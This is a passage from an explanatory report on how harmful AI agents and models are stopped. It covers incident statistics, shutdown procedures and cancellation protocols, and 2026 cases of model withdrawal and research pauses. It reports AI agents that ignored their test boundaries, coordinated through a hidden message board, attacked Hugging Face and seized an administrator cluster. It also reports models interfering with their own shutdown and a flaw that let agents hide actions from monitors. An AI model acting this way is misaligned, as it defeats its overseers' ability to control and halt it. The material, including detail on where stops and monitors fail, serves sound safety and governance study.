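### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened after AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near harms. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and he set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand, which included deciding some cases himself.

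He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, there was no stop. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies made 76 of these stops, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the kind people usually imagine when they hear "kill switch".

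Perez then asked what was missing in the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but did not exist, and he judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and the technology in 126. But for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

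The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often stops work in general, because a stop that prevents harm altogether is less likely to reach a database of harms. The coding rules also excluded action taken after the harm was complete. In one incident, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case still counts as having no stop.

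The two models' coding was also inconsistent. Before Perez resolved their differences, they agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

Perez's finding that legal authority is usually the missing element depends heavily on a rule that required the models to code harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Reclassifying all 331 as technical gaps would lower the legal share from 80 per cent to 28. That is an extreme assumption, but Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical. His own check reclassified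 only 78 disputed cases and lowered the share to 68 per cent.

A more basic limit for judging scope is that the study records whether a stop occurred but not how much it covered. It also has few cases like the checkout agent. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, and among the 30 that lacked the technology for a stop, six involved software agents. Most of the rest involved vehicles and robots.

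### A duty to keep several sites stoppable

Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. He proposes that the law require whoever controls each site to maintain the ability to stop activity there, and to use it when ordered. The agency that oversees a system could order infrastructure companies to interrupt particular agent activity to prevent serious, imminent harm.

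Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Before deployment, a joint plan would bind everyone whose cooperation a stop requires. Physical equipment controlled by an agent would also need a manual control that anyone present could use. Perez gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account.

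The argument for the duty is that stopping an agent at a single site is not enough, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. If a deployer shuts down its own server, someone may be able to restart the program on another. With working stops at several sites, the agent can still be halted if one of them fails.

One objection to a duty to build more stops is that it would not by itself make people use them. People often fail to use the stops they already have, as in the 340 incidents above. Perez himself describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

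Coordination is another difficulty, as Perez concedes. A single authority would need a working connection to every site and have to act in the right order and check the result. Dividing the work among several agencies would make this harder. Voluntary cooperation is fragile too. Companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but a participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

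More stops also give attackers more to exploit. An impostor who could issue a valid order to a cloud provider could shut down a hospital's agents. Attackers may also disable the stop. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's automatic shutdown system. Perez therefore wants every stop command to carry proof of the sender's identity and authority, with checks that the agent cannot influence.

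The proposal also leaves a problem of scope, because the site where someone applies the stop may serve far more than the task tree they want to halt. The servers that run the checkout agent's model also answer requests from thousands of other customers, and cutting the power would affect all of those customers. To stop only the checkout agent's work, the operator has to know which requests belong to it. Each request would need a label showing its origin, much like the records that EU trading firms keep for their orders, and every subagent and scheduled job would have to inherit that label.

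## How a stop order travels down a tree of agents

Suppose the harness labels everything the checkout agent starts, and the programmer decides to halt the whole task tree. The stop order still has to reach every part of the tree, but the subagents may be launching programs at that moment, one of them may be running on another computer, and the agent that started it may have crashed. A harness that kills processes in the wrong sequence can also leave new ones running.

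### Six steps in order

The harness, or a separate program that controls shutdowns, can halt the tree as follows:

1. Forbid new starts, including tools, subagents, programs and requests to the model.
2. Disable schedules, such as the nightly job, and anything that starts work when an agent falls silent.
3. Find the task tree from records that the agents cannot edit.
4. Ask each part to stop, and give it a short grace period, for example ten seconds.
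5. Kill whatever is still running.
6. Revoke the credentials that the work used.

Most of these steps appear in Lu's coordinated shutdown. Lu requires a particular sequence only where stopping the agent would trigger other work or interrupt a service that must continue. The rest of the sequence here follows from how agents and operating systems behave.

If the harness checks for a stop order only once per model reply, it can start new tools after the order arrives, because one reply can contain several tool calls. For example, if a reply contains five calls and the order arrives while the second tool is running, the other three will still start. Joshi notes that checking before every tool start and every model request closes this gap but requires more checks. Joshi also compares two ways of sending the order to the harness. A key press or an operating system signal is simple but doesn't include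 a reason for the stop. A structured message can name the person who ordered the stop, and the harness can handle it before other messages in the queue.

The records for the third step should show what started each subagent, program and scheduled job, where it runs and which permissions it uses. The harness should write each entry before the subagent, program or job starts, as Joshi's harness does for tool calls that change something. Otherwise, a crash between the start and the entry could leave a process with no record.

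The agents must not be able to edit these records. An agent tidying its working folder could delete them by mistake, and the stop would then miss everything they listed. Lu applies this rule both to agents under test and to agents that help run the test, for instance by reviewing results, because the helpers can behave unsafely too. Neither kind may change the shutdown controls either, and a shutdown halts both.

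The grace period lets a program finish writing a file or close a database connection. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many computers, allows 30 seconds by default before it kills a program. But a harmful program can keep doing damage during that time. A subagent that is deleting a hundred files a second would delete a thousand more in a ten-second grace period, so the harness should kill it at once.

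Revoking credentials comes last because the earlier steps may need them. The harness may need the programmer's cloud account to delete the nightly job, and a subagent may need the payment service's key to remove a test customer it created. Once the credentials are revoked, a helper missing from the records can no longer change the team's code. But if a thief has the credential, the company should revoke it first, even if some of the cleanup then fails.

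### Work that starts when an agent falls silent

Developers have good reason to build programs like the one in Lu's example, which starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops, because agents crash and those crashes need to be detected.

In the checkout case, the agent might write the time to a file every 30 seconds while a watcher program reads the file once a minute. If the latest entry is more than two minutes old, the watcher treats the agent as crashed and starts a new one with the same instructions. The programmer presses Stop at 3:00, and everything halts except the watcher. By 3:03, the watcher has started a new agent, which is changing the wrong version of the code again.

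A crane stops when it loses its radio signal, but the watcher triggers an action when the agent stops writing the time to the file. The harness therefore has to disable the watcher before it stops the agent. If it can't do so immediately, it can keep writing the time to the file itself until the watcher is disabled.

Watchers are hard to find because they may lie outside the task tree. The company might have a monitoring service that restarts any failed agent, and the checkout agent's records would not mention it. Similarly, Kubernetes is designed to start a replacement if an administrator has told it to keep three instances of a program running and then kills one. To stop the program for good, the administrator has to delete or change that instruction.

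Sometimes other people depend on the agent's work, as they would if the checkout agent also answered customers' questions. A trusted replacement then has to take over first, as Lu advises, so this step can take longer than all the others combined.

### Why new starts have to be blocked first

Suppose four subagents each start a helper program every 10 seconds, and the harness needs 5 seconds to list the tree. If the list shows the tree as it was when the listing began, the number of helpers missing from it is on average

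*m* = *n* × *t* / *T* = 4 × 5 / 10 = 2

where *n* is the number of subagents, *t* is the time the listing takes and *T* is the time between starts. The harness kills everything on its list, and about two helpers keep running. On a bad day it could be four, if all the subagents happen to start a helper during those 5 seconds.

Repeating the procedure may not solve the problem. If the helpers also start helpers every 10 seconds, a second pass kills the two survivors but misses an average of one new process, and a third misses an average of half a process, so the harness gradually catches up. If each listing took 12 seconds instead, every pass would leave about 1.2 new processes for each one it killed, and the harness would fall further behind.

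Once no new agents or programs can start, the tree can only shrink, so one accurate list of what is still running is enough to stop the rest. But the harness can block only the starts that go through it. A script that is already running can launch programs directly, so new starts also have to be blocked in the operating system.

Linux provides this through *control groups*, which are sets of processes that the system manages together. A new process automatically joins its parent's group. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, moving a process to another group requires permission to write to the group that contains both groups. If the harness puts the agent in its own group and withholds that permission, the agent's programs can't leave it, though they could easily leave the process group described earlier.

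The harness can then kill the whole group by writing 1 to the group's *cgroup.kill* file. This kills every process in the group and in any groups nested inside it, and the kernel also handles processes that start during the kill, so the harness doesn't need a list of processes. The kill allows no grace period, but the harness can provide one by first capping the number of processes in the group at or below the number already running. Existing processes can then finish, but any attempt to start another fails.

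Linux can also freeze a group, which suspends its processes until someone unfreezes them. This gives the programmer time to decide what to keep. The freeze isn't immediate, and a separate file shows when it is complete. The Linux kernel documentation notes that a process that starts at the same moment as the freeze can still enter the group. The harness can kill frozen processes, but they can't clean up after themselves. They also can't send their regular signals, so freezing the checkout agent would set off the watcher just as killing it would.

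Control groups work only within one computer, so they don't reach a subagent on a remote server or the cloud company's nightly job. They can also miss a program if the agent asked another service on the same computer to start it, because the program normally joins that service's group.

Joshi recommends testing for such races by stopping the agent at each phase of its work and repeating the riskiest phases thirty times. The test should number the events in order, because two events can share the same millisecond. A test that relied on the clock could count a tool that started just before the stop as having started after it.

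### Four ways to deliver the order

The harness still has to get the order to agents outside its own computer. Suppose the tree goes four levels below the harness, a message takes half a second to pass from one program to the next, and the longest action an agent cannot interrupt takes 30 seconds.

When a stop order passes from parent to child, the harness tells the first agent, which tells its subagents, and so on. The time to reach the lowest level is the depth of the tree times the delay per hop, here 4 × 0.5 = 2 seconds. Each agent only has to know its own children, so no one needs a complete list of agents. But if one parent has crashed, the order never reaches anything below it. A parent that reads messages only between actions can also delay the order by 30 seconds, and four such parents in a row could delay it by two minutes. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in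 tests, so the order should not depend on an agent to relay it.

In a **broadcast**, a controller sends the order directly to every agent at once, so the delay is the time taken by the slowest delivery, half a second in this case. A failed parent agent doesn't stop the order from reaching its children. But the controller needs a complete list of agents or a channel that every agent listens to, and an agent behind a broken connection won't receive the order. The controller can repeat the order until each agent acknowledges it, and each agent should treat a second copy as the same order.

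A **flag** is a shared setting that the controller changes from "run" to "stop" and that each agent reads at intervals. If an agent checks every 10 seconds, it may read the flag just before the change and start a 30-second action just before the next check. The longest delay is the interval plus the longest action, or 40 seconds. A flag also helps with the race, because a new helper can read it before doing anything else. The designer has to decide in advance whether an agent continues or stops if the network is cut and it can't read the flag.

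With a **lease**, the controller gives each agent permission to run for 60 seconds and keeps renewing it. To stop the agents, the controller stops renewing. An agent with a newly renewed lease can run for another 60 seconds, and it may start a 30-second action just before the lease expires. An agent with a slow clock will also run slightly past the expiry. A clock that loses 1 per cent stretches 60 seconds by about 0.6 seconds, so an allowance of one second is enough here. The longest delay is 60 + 1 + 30 = 91 seconds.

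| Delivery | Longest delay | Example | If a parent is dead | If the network is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | Depth × delay per hop | 2 seconds | Everything below it keeps running | Everything beyond the cut keeps running |
| Broadcast | Slowest single delivery | 0.5 seconds | No effect | Agents beyond the cut keep running |
| Flag | Interval + longest action | 40 seconds | No effect | Agents continue or stop, as the designer chose |
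| Lease | Lease + clock allowance + longest action | 91 seconds | No effect if the controller grants every lease | Agents stop when their leases expire |

The first two figures are how long the order takes to arrive. If an agent is in the middle of its 30-second action when the order arrives, it stops up to 30 seconds later.

The lease is the slowest of the four methods in this example, but it is the only one that limits how long an agent can run with no connection. If the controller fails, the lease also stops agents that are working properly, much as a failed wireless network stops warehouse trucks, and choosing its length involves the same trade-off. A harness can broadcast the order for speed and rely on leases to stop agents that the broadcast doesn't reach.

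Leases can add up if agents grant them to each other. Suppose each parent gives its children 60-second leases. Just before the first agent's lease expires, it may renew its child's lease for another 60 seconds, and the child may then do the same for its own child. An agent at the fourth level could still be running after almost 240 seconds. To prevent this, the controller can grant every lease itself, or each child's lease can end no later than its parent's.

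A laptop may also go to sleep during a lease and wake up an hour later, so the harness should check the agent's lease before every action. Joshi describes a similar lease for the right to write to a conversation's log, which the harness checks at every write. A lease is even more reliable when something outside the agent enforces it. If a credential expires after 60 seconds, the service that accepts it will then refuse the agent even if the agent's own check is broken.

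### Structured concurrency

The procedure would be easier if no part of the tree could become an orphan. *Structured concurrency* is a way of writing programs that aims to prevent orphans. A task may start other tasks only inside a marked block of code, and the block can't end until all those tasks have ended. Python's standard library has such a block, called a *task group*.

In the checkout case, the agent opens a block and starts its two subagents in it. If the code search finishes first, the block waits for the subagent that is rewriting the tests. If the programmer cancels the block, the program cancels both subagents and waits for them to end before it continues. Each subagent can open its own block under the same rule. The running tasks therefore always form a tree, and a parent can't finish before its children do. In the designs from earlier sections, a shared stop signal goes to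 all the subagents, but the main agent doesn't necessarily wait for them to stop.

The rule prevents several things programmers want. The trial shop can't stay up after the agent's block ends, and a subagent can't continue a long test after the agent has reported back. The nightly job can't belong to the block either, since the block would have to stay open as long as the job existed.

A programmer who wants to keep the trial shop running can start it in a wider block, such as one for the whole working session. Stopping the agent then leaves the shop running, but stopping the session ends it. Someone has to choose the block when the shop starts, so the programmer who presses Stop doesn't have to work out later which programs were meant to keep running.

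The guarantee has limits. Cancellation usually works only if the task responds to it, so a subagent that doesn't respond keeps the block open and the stop hangs. A hang is still better than a false report of success, because the programmer can see that something is wrong. The blocks also exist only inside the program that created them, so if someone kills the harness outright, a web server it launched as a separate process may survive, and so may a subagent on another computer. The harness still needs control groups to stop the web server and leases to stop the remote subagent.

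### Owners and dependants in Kubernetes

Kubernetes handles the same problem for programs spread over many computers. It records which object owns which. A scheduled job, for instance, owns the runs it has started, and each run owns the containers that do its work. An administrator who deletes an owner has three choices for its dependants.

By default it deletes the owner immediately and then removes the dependants in the background, so the dependants keep running for a while after the owner is gone. It can also remove the dependants first and keep the owner on the list, marked for deletion, until they are gone. The third option deletes only the owner and orphans the dependants, which continue without it. An administrator can use this to replace the owner without interrupting the work.

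Removing an agent's subagents before the agent itself is usually safest, because the agent stays on the screen and the programmer can see that the tree has not finished stopping. If the agent disappeared at once, the programmer could easily forget its subagents.

Suspending a scheduled job in Kubernetes does less than deleting it. It prevents future runs but doesn't stop those that have already started. If the programmer suspends the nightly job at five past two, the run that began at two o'clock continues unless the programmer suspends or deletes that run too. The second step of the procedure therefore doesn't replace the fourth and fifth, even for the same job.

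### Cancelling work at another organisation

When the checkout agent hands work to another company, the harness can't kill the process doing that work or look at the computer it runs on, and can only send a cancellation under a protocol that both sides use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, covers ordinary requests. If the tool's server runs on the same computer, the harness cancels a request by sending the server a notice with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. Over the web, the harness closes the connection where it was waiting for the reply, and the server must treat this as a cancellation. A network fault that breaks the connection has the same effect.

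The server *should* then stop the work, free its resources and send no reply. In such specifications, "should" is a recommendation that, unlike "must", allows exceptions. The server may also ignore a cancellation notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. It doesn't acknowledge the notice, so the harness can't tell which of these happened.

The Model Context Protocol also recommends a time limit for every request, after which the harness should cancel it. The harness may restart the timer whenever the server reports progress, but it should always enforce an overall maximum. Otherwise, a faulty server could keep a request open forever by reporting progress.

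For long jobs, a server can reply immediately with an identifier and do the work later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for this, which includes a separate cancel command that the server must acknowledge. But "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work". After acknowledging the command, the server may still list the task as working, and the task may later finish as if no one had cancelled it.

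The harness may discard its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This saves memory, but the harness can then no longer check whether the work stopped. The harness should save the task's identifier where a crash won't erase it, because it needs the identifier to cancel the task. Over the web, the message's header must also include the identifier, which helps the cancellation reach the server that holds the task.

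Tasks can have their own time limit, after which the server may mark them as failed and delete them. Unlike a lease, this limit doesn't oblige the server to stop the work, and the server can choose not to set one.

A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), is for agents that delegate work to other agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The harness can read a task's identifier and state, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. If a supplier's agent has started three subagents to change the payment page, the harness can't list them or cancel them one by one. It can only cancel the task it delegated and rely on the supplier to stop the subagents.

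Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server tries to cancel the task but doesn't guarantee success, because the task may already have ended or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. Repeating the order is safe because several cancellations have the same effect as one. A cancelled task can't accept further messages, so a late message from the harness won't restart it.

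Some replies are ambiguous. A second cancellation may produce the error "task not found" because the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. The same error can mean that the identifier is wrong or that the harness lacks permission to see the task, since the A2A Protocol advises servers not to distinguish between a task that doesn't exist and one the harness isn't allowed to see.

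By default, the call that sends work doesn't return until the task has ended or needs input, so the harness doesn't receive the task's identifier until then. To cancel the task sooner, the harness has to ask the server for a list of tasks and find it there. It can avoid this by choosing the option that makes the call return immediately.

The two standards also treat a lost connection differently. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary MCP request over the web, but an A2A task continues even if no client is connected. A developer who assumes both work the same way could leave the supplier's agent running.

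| Type of work | How to cancel it | Must the receiver stop? | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP request | Send a notice, or close the connection | No, but it should | Counts as a cancellation over the web |
| MCP task | Send a cancel command | No, it only has to acknowledge | The task can continue |
| A2A task | Send a cancel command | No, it only has to try | The task continues |

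Silence after a cancellation is weak evidence that the task has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A service, tells developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. A task that kept running without sending updates would look the same from outside.

The Agent Client Protocol addresses the tree more directly. The receiver can choose whether to cancel a request and all its related nested activities, but it must answer the original request either way. If it doesn't cancel, it sends its normal reply, so the sender eventually learns that the order had no effect.

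There are good reasons to let a receiver decline a stop order. A payment service may be halfway through moving money between two accounts, and finishing the transfer may be safer than abandoning it. The receiver also knows its own systems better than the sender does. But a receiver can also decline for bad reasons, or fail to stop because of a fault, and none of these protocols lets the sender force it to stop.

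The programmer's company can prepare for this by giving the supplier's agent a credential that expires after ten minutes unless the company renews it. If the supplier ignores a cancellation, the company stops renewing the credential, and within ten minutes the agent can no longer change the shop's code. The agent can still work on any code it has already copied.

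## Stopping copies and whole models

The programmer can at least send the supplier's agent a cancellation, because the delegated task has an identifier. No identifier links the checkout agent to its copies. Suppose the problem is the date fault from the earlier example, which lies in the model itself. A colleague's agent and an agent that schedules payments for a bank in another country use the same model. Both will make the same mistake, and neither appears in the programmer's task tree.

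A harness can record which agent started each subagent, but neither the bank's agent nor the checkout agent started the other. They share only the model. Many copies work for other customers, and some run on computers that neither the programmer nor the model's developer controls. To stop the copies, someone has to act on something they depend on, such as an account, a set of servers or the chips.

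### From the account to the chip

The nearest point of control is the customer's *account* with the model's provider. If the provider suspends the account of the programmer's company, all of that company's agents lose access to the model, including the colleague's. The bank's agent keeps running because the bank has its own account. A provider can also limit an account without closing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

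The next place to stop a model is the *serving platform*, the servers that hold its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and answer requests. The operator can withdraw the model there, which cuts off every account at once, including the bank's. The operator can also check every copy's work and halt only the one that misbehaves. OpenAI does this for Astra with automatic classifiers that look for unauthorised actions. When they pause a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task came from another company's software through OpenAI's programming interface, it stops. OpenAI warns that the classifiers will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

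Neither lever works on a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The user needs no account with the developer, and the requests never pass through the developer's servers. The developer can take the file off the internet, but people who already have it can keep using it.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the attack on its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, where no model provider could interrupt the analysis. A provider would also have been unable to interrupt an attacker who ran the model this way.

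A *cloud provider* can switch off the computers it rents out, whatever model they run, so it can stop a copy of an open-weight model on a rented machine. But the provider may not know which model a customer is running, or whether the machine also does unrelated work. The customer may also be able to restart the copy with another provider. Switching off one machine would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and the software that directed them could move between public services.

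A stop command would reach furthest if it acted on the *chips*, because a large model needs them wherever it runs, even in a private data centre that no cloud provider controls. Stopping them remotely would require a switch in the chip, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that its products had none. A chip also performs the same arithmetic for a faulty model as for a sound one, so the switch alone could not single out the model that misreads dates.

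### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered a stop that matched none of the controls Anthropic had. On 9 June the company had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities.

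At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

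Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. Knowing a user's location would not have helped much, because the order covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris. Business accounts would have been even harder to sort by nationality, since people of many nationalities may share one.

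The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a first set of US organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products. Anthropic said it would restore access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Fable 5 had been public for three days before the order and was offline for almost three weeks.

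Anthropic could switch off a model or an account, but it had no way to switch off users by nationality. To comply, it had to cut off all users of the two models, the smallest group it could stop that was certain to include everyone the order covered. A stop command can only target groups that someone has built the system to separate beforehand. The EU's rule that trading firms must record who is responsible for each trading order when they send it reflects the same constraint.

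*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to have internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would be expensive. Anthropic said Fable reached hundreds of millions of people, and checking their nationality would mean collecting sensitive documents from all of them in case of an order that may never come. The next order might depend on something else, such as a user's employer or profession, and no provider can prepare for every possibility.

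Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Blocking a kind of request fits the stated cause better than excluding foreigners, because an American could use the bypass just as easily. Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern to weigh against it.

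The wider stop still had one advantage, because a withdrawn model can't respond even to bypass techniques that nobody has discovered yet. A classifier aimed at a known technique may miss the next one, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses.

### Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies each had to stop them without knowing what the other knew. The agents were copies working on separate tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, and most of them should have had no contact with one another. But they communicated through an improvised message board, where, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, they adopted goals from each other. The goals therefore spread between agents that had no common parent, so halting one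 agent and everything it started would have left the others running.

Stopping one model would not have been enough either. An internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. A stop that covered every copy would also have halted the agents that read the message board and declined to join in.

Hugging Face acted on everything it controlled. It closed the route the agents had used to get in, removed them from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. On 16 July, when it disclosed the attack, it still did not know which model the agents ran on.

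These measures protected Hugging Face but left the agents running. OpenAI says that from 13 to 19 July the agents turned to its internal networks and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the active ExploitGym runs. It did not yet know that these agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the developer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

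OpenAI then widened the halt by quarantining the research model's weights, which should make it harder to start new copies, and by pausing other research with similar risks.

An earlier intervention had covered too little. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal service that supplied software packages. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board, but left the agents free to do the same thing again. The people leading the response did not understand the board's significance, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

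### What the laboratories paused

Most of the later pauses applied to kinds of work, because OpenAI had to decide which of its other activities might go wrong in the same way. It used several criteria, which did not cover the same activities.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

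Another pause covered only some types of training. For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, along with other research and work on customer products, Fortune (2026) reports.

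The two-week pause alone would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking an evaluation and the model behind most of the activity was never intended for release. The halt based on tool use fit the incident better.

OpenAI also sorted work by model capability. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it now requires the strictest security for Astra and for all work related to cyberattacks. Many of these workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run but kept some smaller experimental runs paused.

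Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed narrower halts. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise, for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because a company can suspend a risky activity without suspending the model that performs it.

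OpenAI's September pause was wider. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the Press Trust of India quotes the company as saying it had paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use, "defined broadly", for its most capable models. A pause based on both capability and tool use, and applied to evaluations as well as training, would have covered the runs that attacked Hugging Face.

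That pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that customers' copies had kept running. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had barred internet access and fixed flaws that its agents had found while trying to break out of their test environments.

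| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | One workload at a time |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Training environments after several weeks |
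| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | 1 October |

OpenAI has also introduced a much narrower stop for individual runs. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A harmful run could thus continue for about an hour after detection, which is one reason OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

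OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needed for the narrow stop adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, whether or not anything goes wrong. The stop also depends on what the monitors can detect. According to The Straits Times, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

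### Identifiers for copies

Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation that notices such activity may, like Hugging Face, not know whom to ask to stop it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. For example, if the bank's agent paid a supplier on the wrong date, the supplier could report the identifier to the model's provider. The provider could then find the instance, see which model version it used and look for the same fault in other copies of that version.

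According to the paper, identifiers are most worthwhile where an AI system can have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. The implementation it suggests relies on the companies that deploy the systems, so someone running an open-weight model at home could leave the identifier out. Identifiers also harm privacy if they let outsiders link a user's activity across services.

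*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents or their users, shape how agents interact, and help detect and remedy harm. One proposal is to give agents a channel separate from other internet traffic. A website under attack could then close that channel while people kept using the site.

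Identifiers and channels work best for agents whose operators cooperate. The agents in the July attack had already ignored the boundaries of their test, so they might well have used the ordinary channel if the agents' channel had closed. A service could refuse all unlabelled traffic, but that would also turn away many ordinary visitors.

The task identifiers in the A2A protocol and the Model Context Protocol provide some of the groundwork, but a client cannot learn from them which other tasks depend on the same model.

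### Off-switches in chips

An identifier helps to find a copy, but halting it also requires control over the computer where it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building that control into the chip. The chip would need a licence to operate, much as an agent needs a lease. It would generate a random number, and the licence issuer would return a digitally signed licence for that number. Circuits in the chip called *security blocks* would check the signature. Because the number changes each time, nobody could reuse an old licence.

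The issuer would stop the chip by withholding its next licence. This would also work in a private data centre, and against a copy whose operator refuses to cooperate. Petrie's design puts thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, so an attacker who tampers with one gains little.

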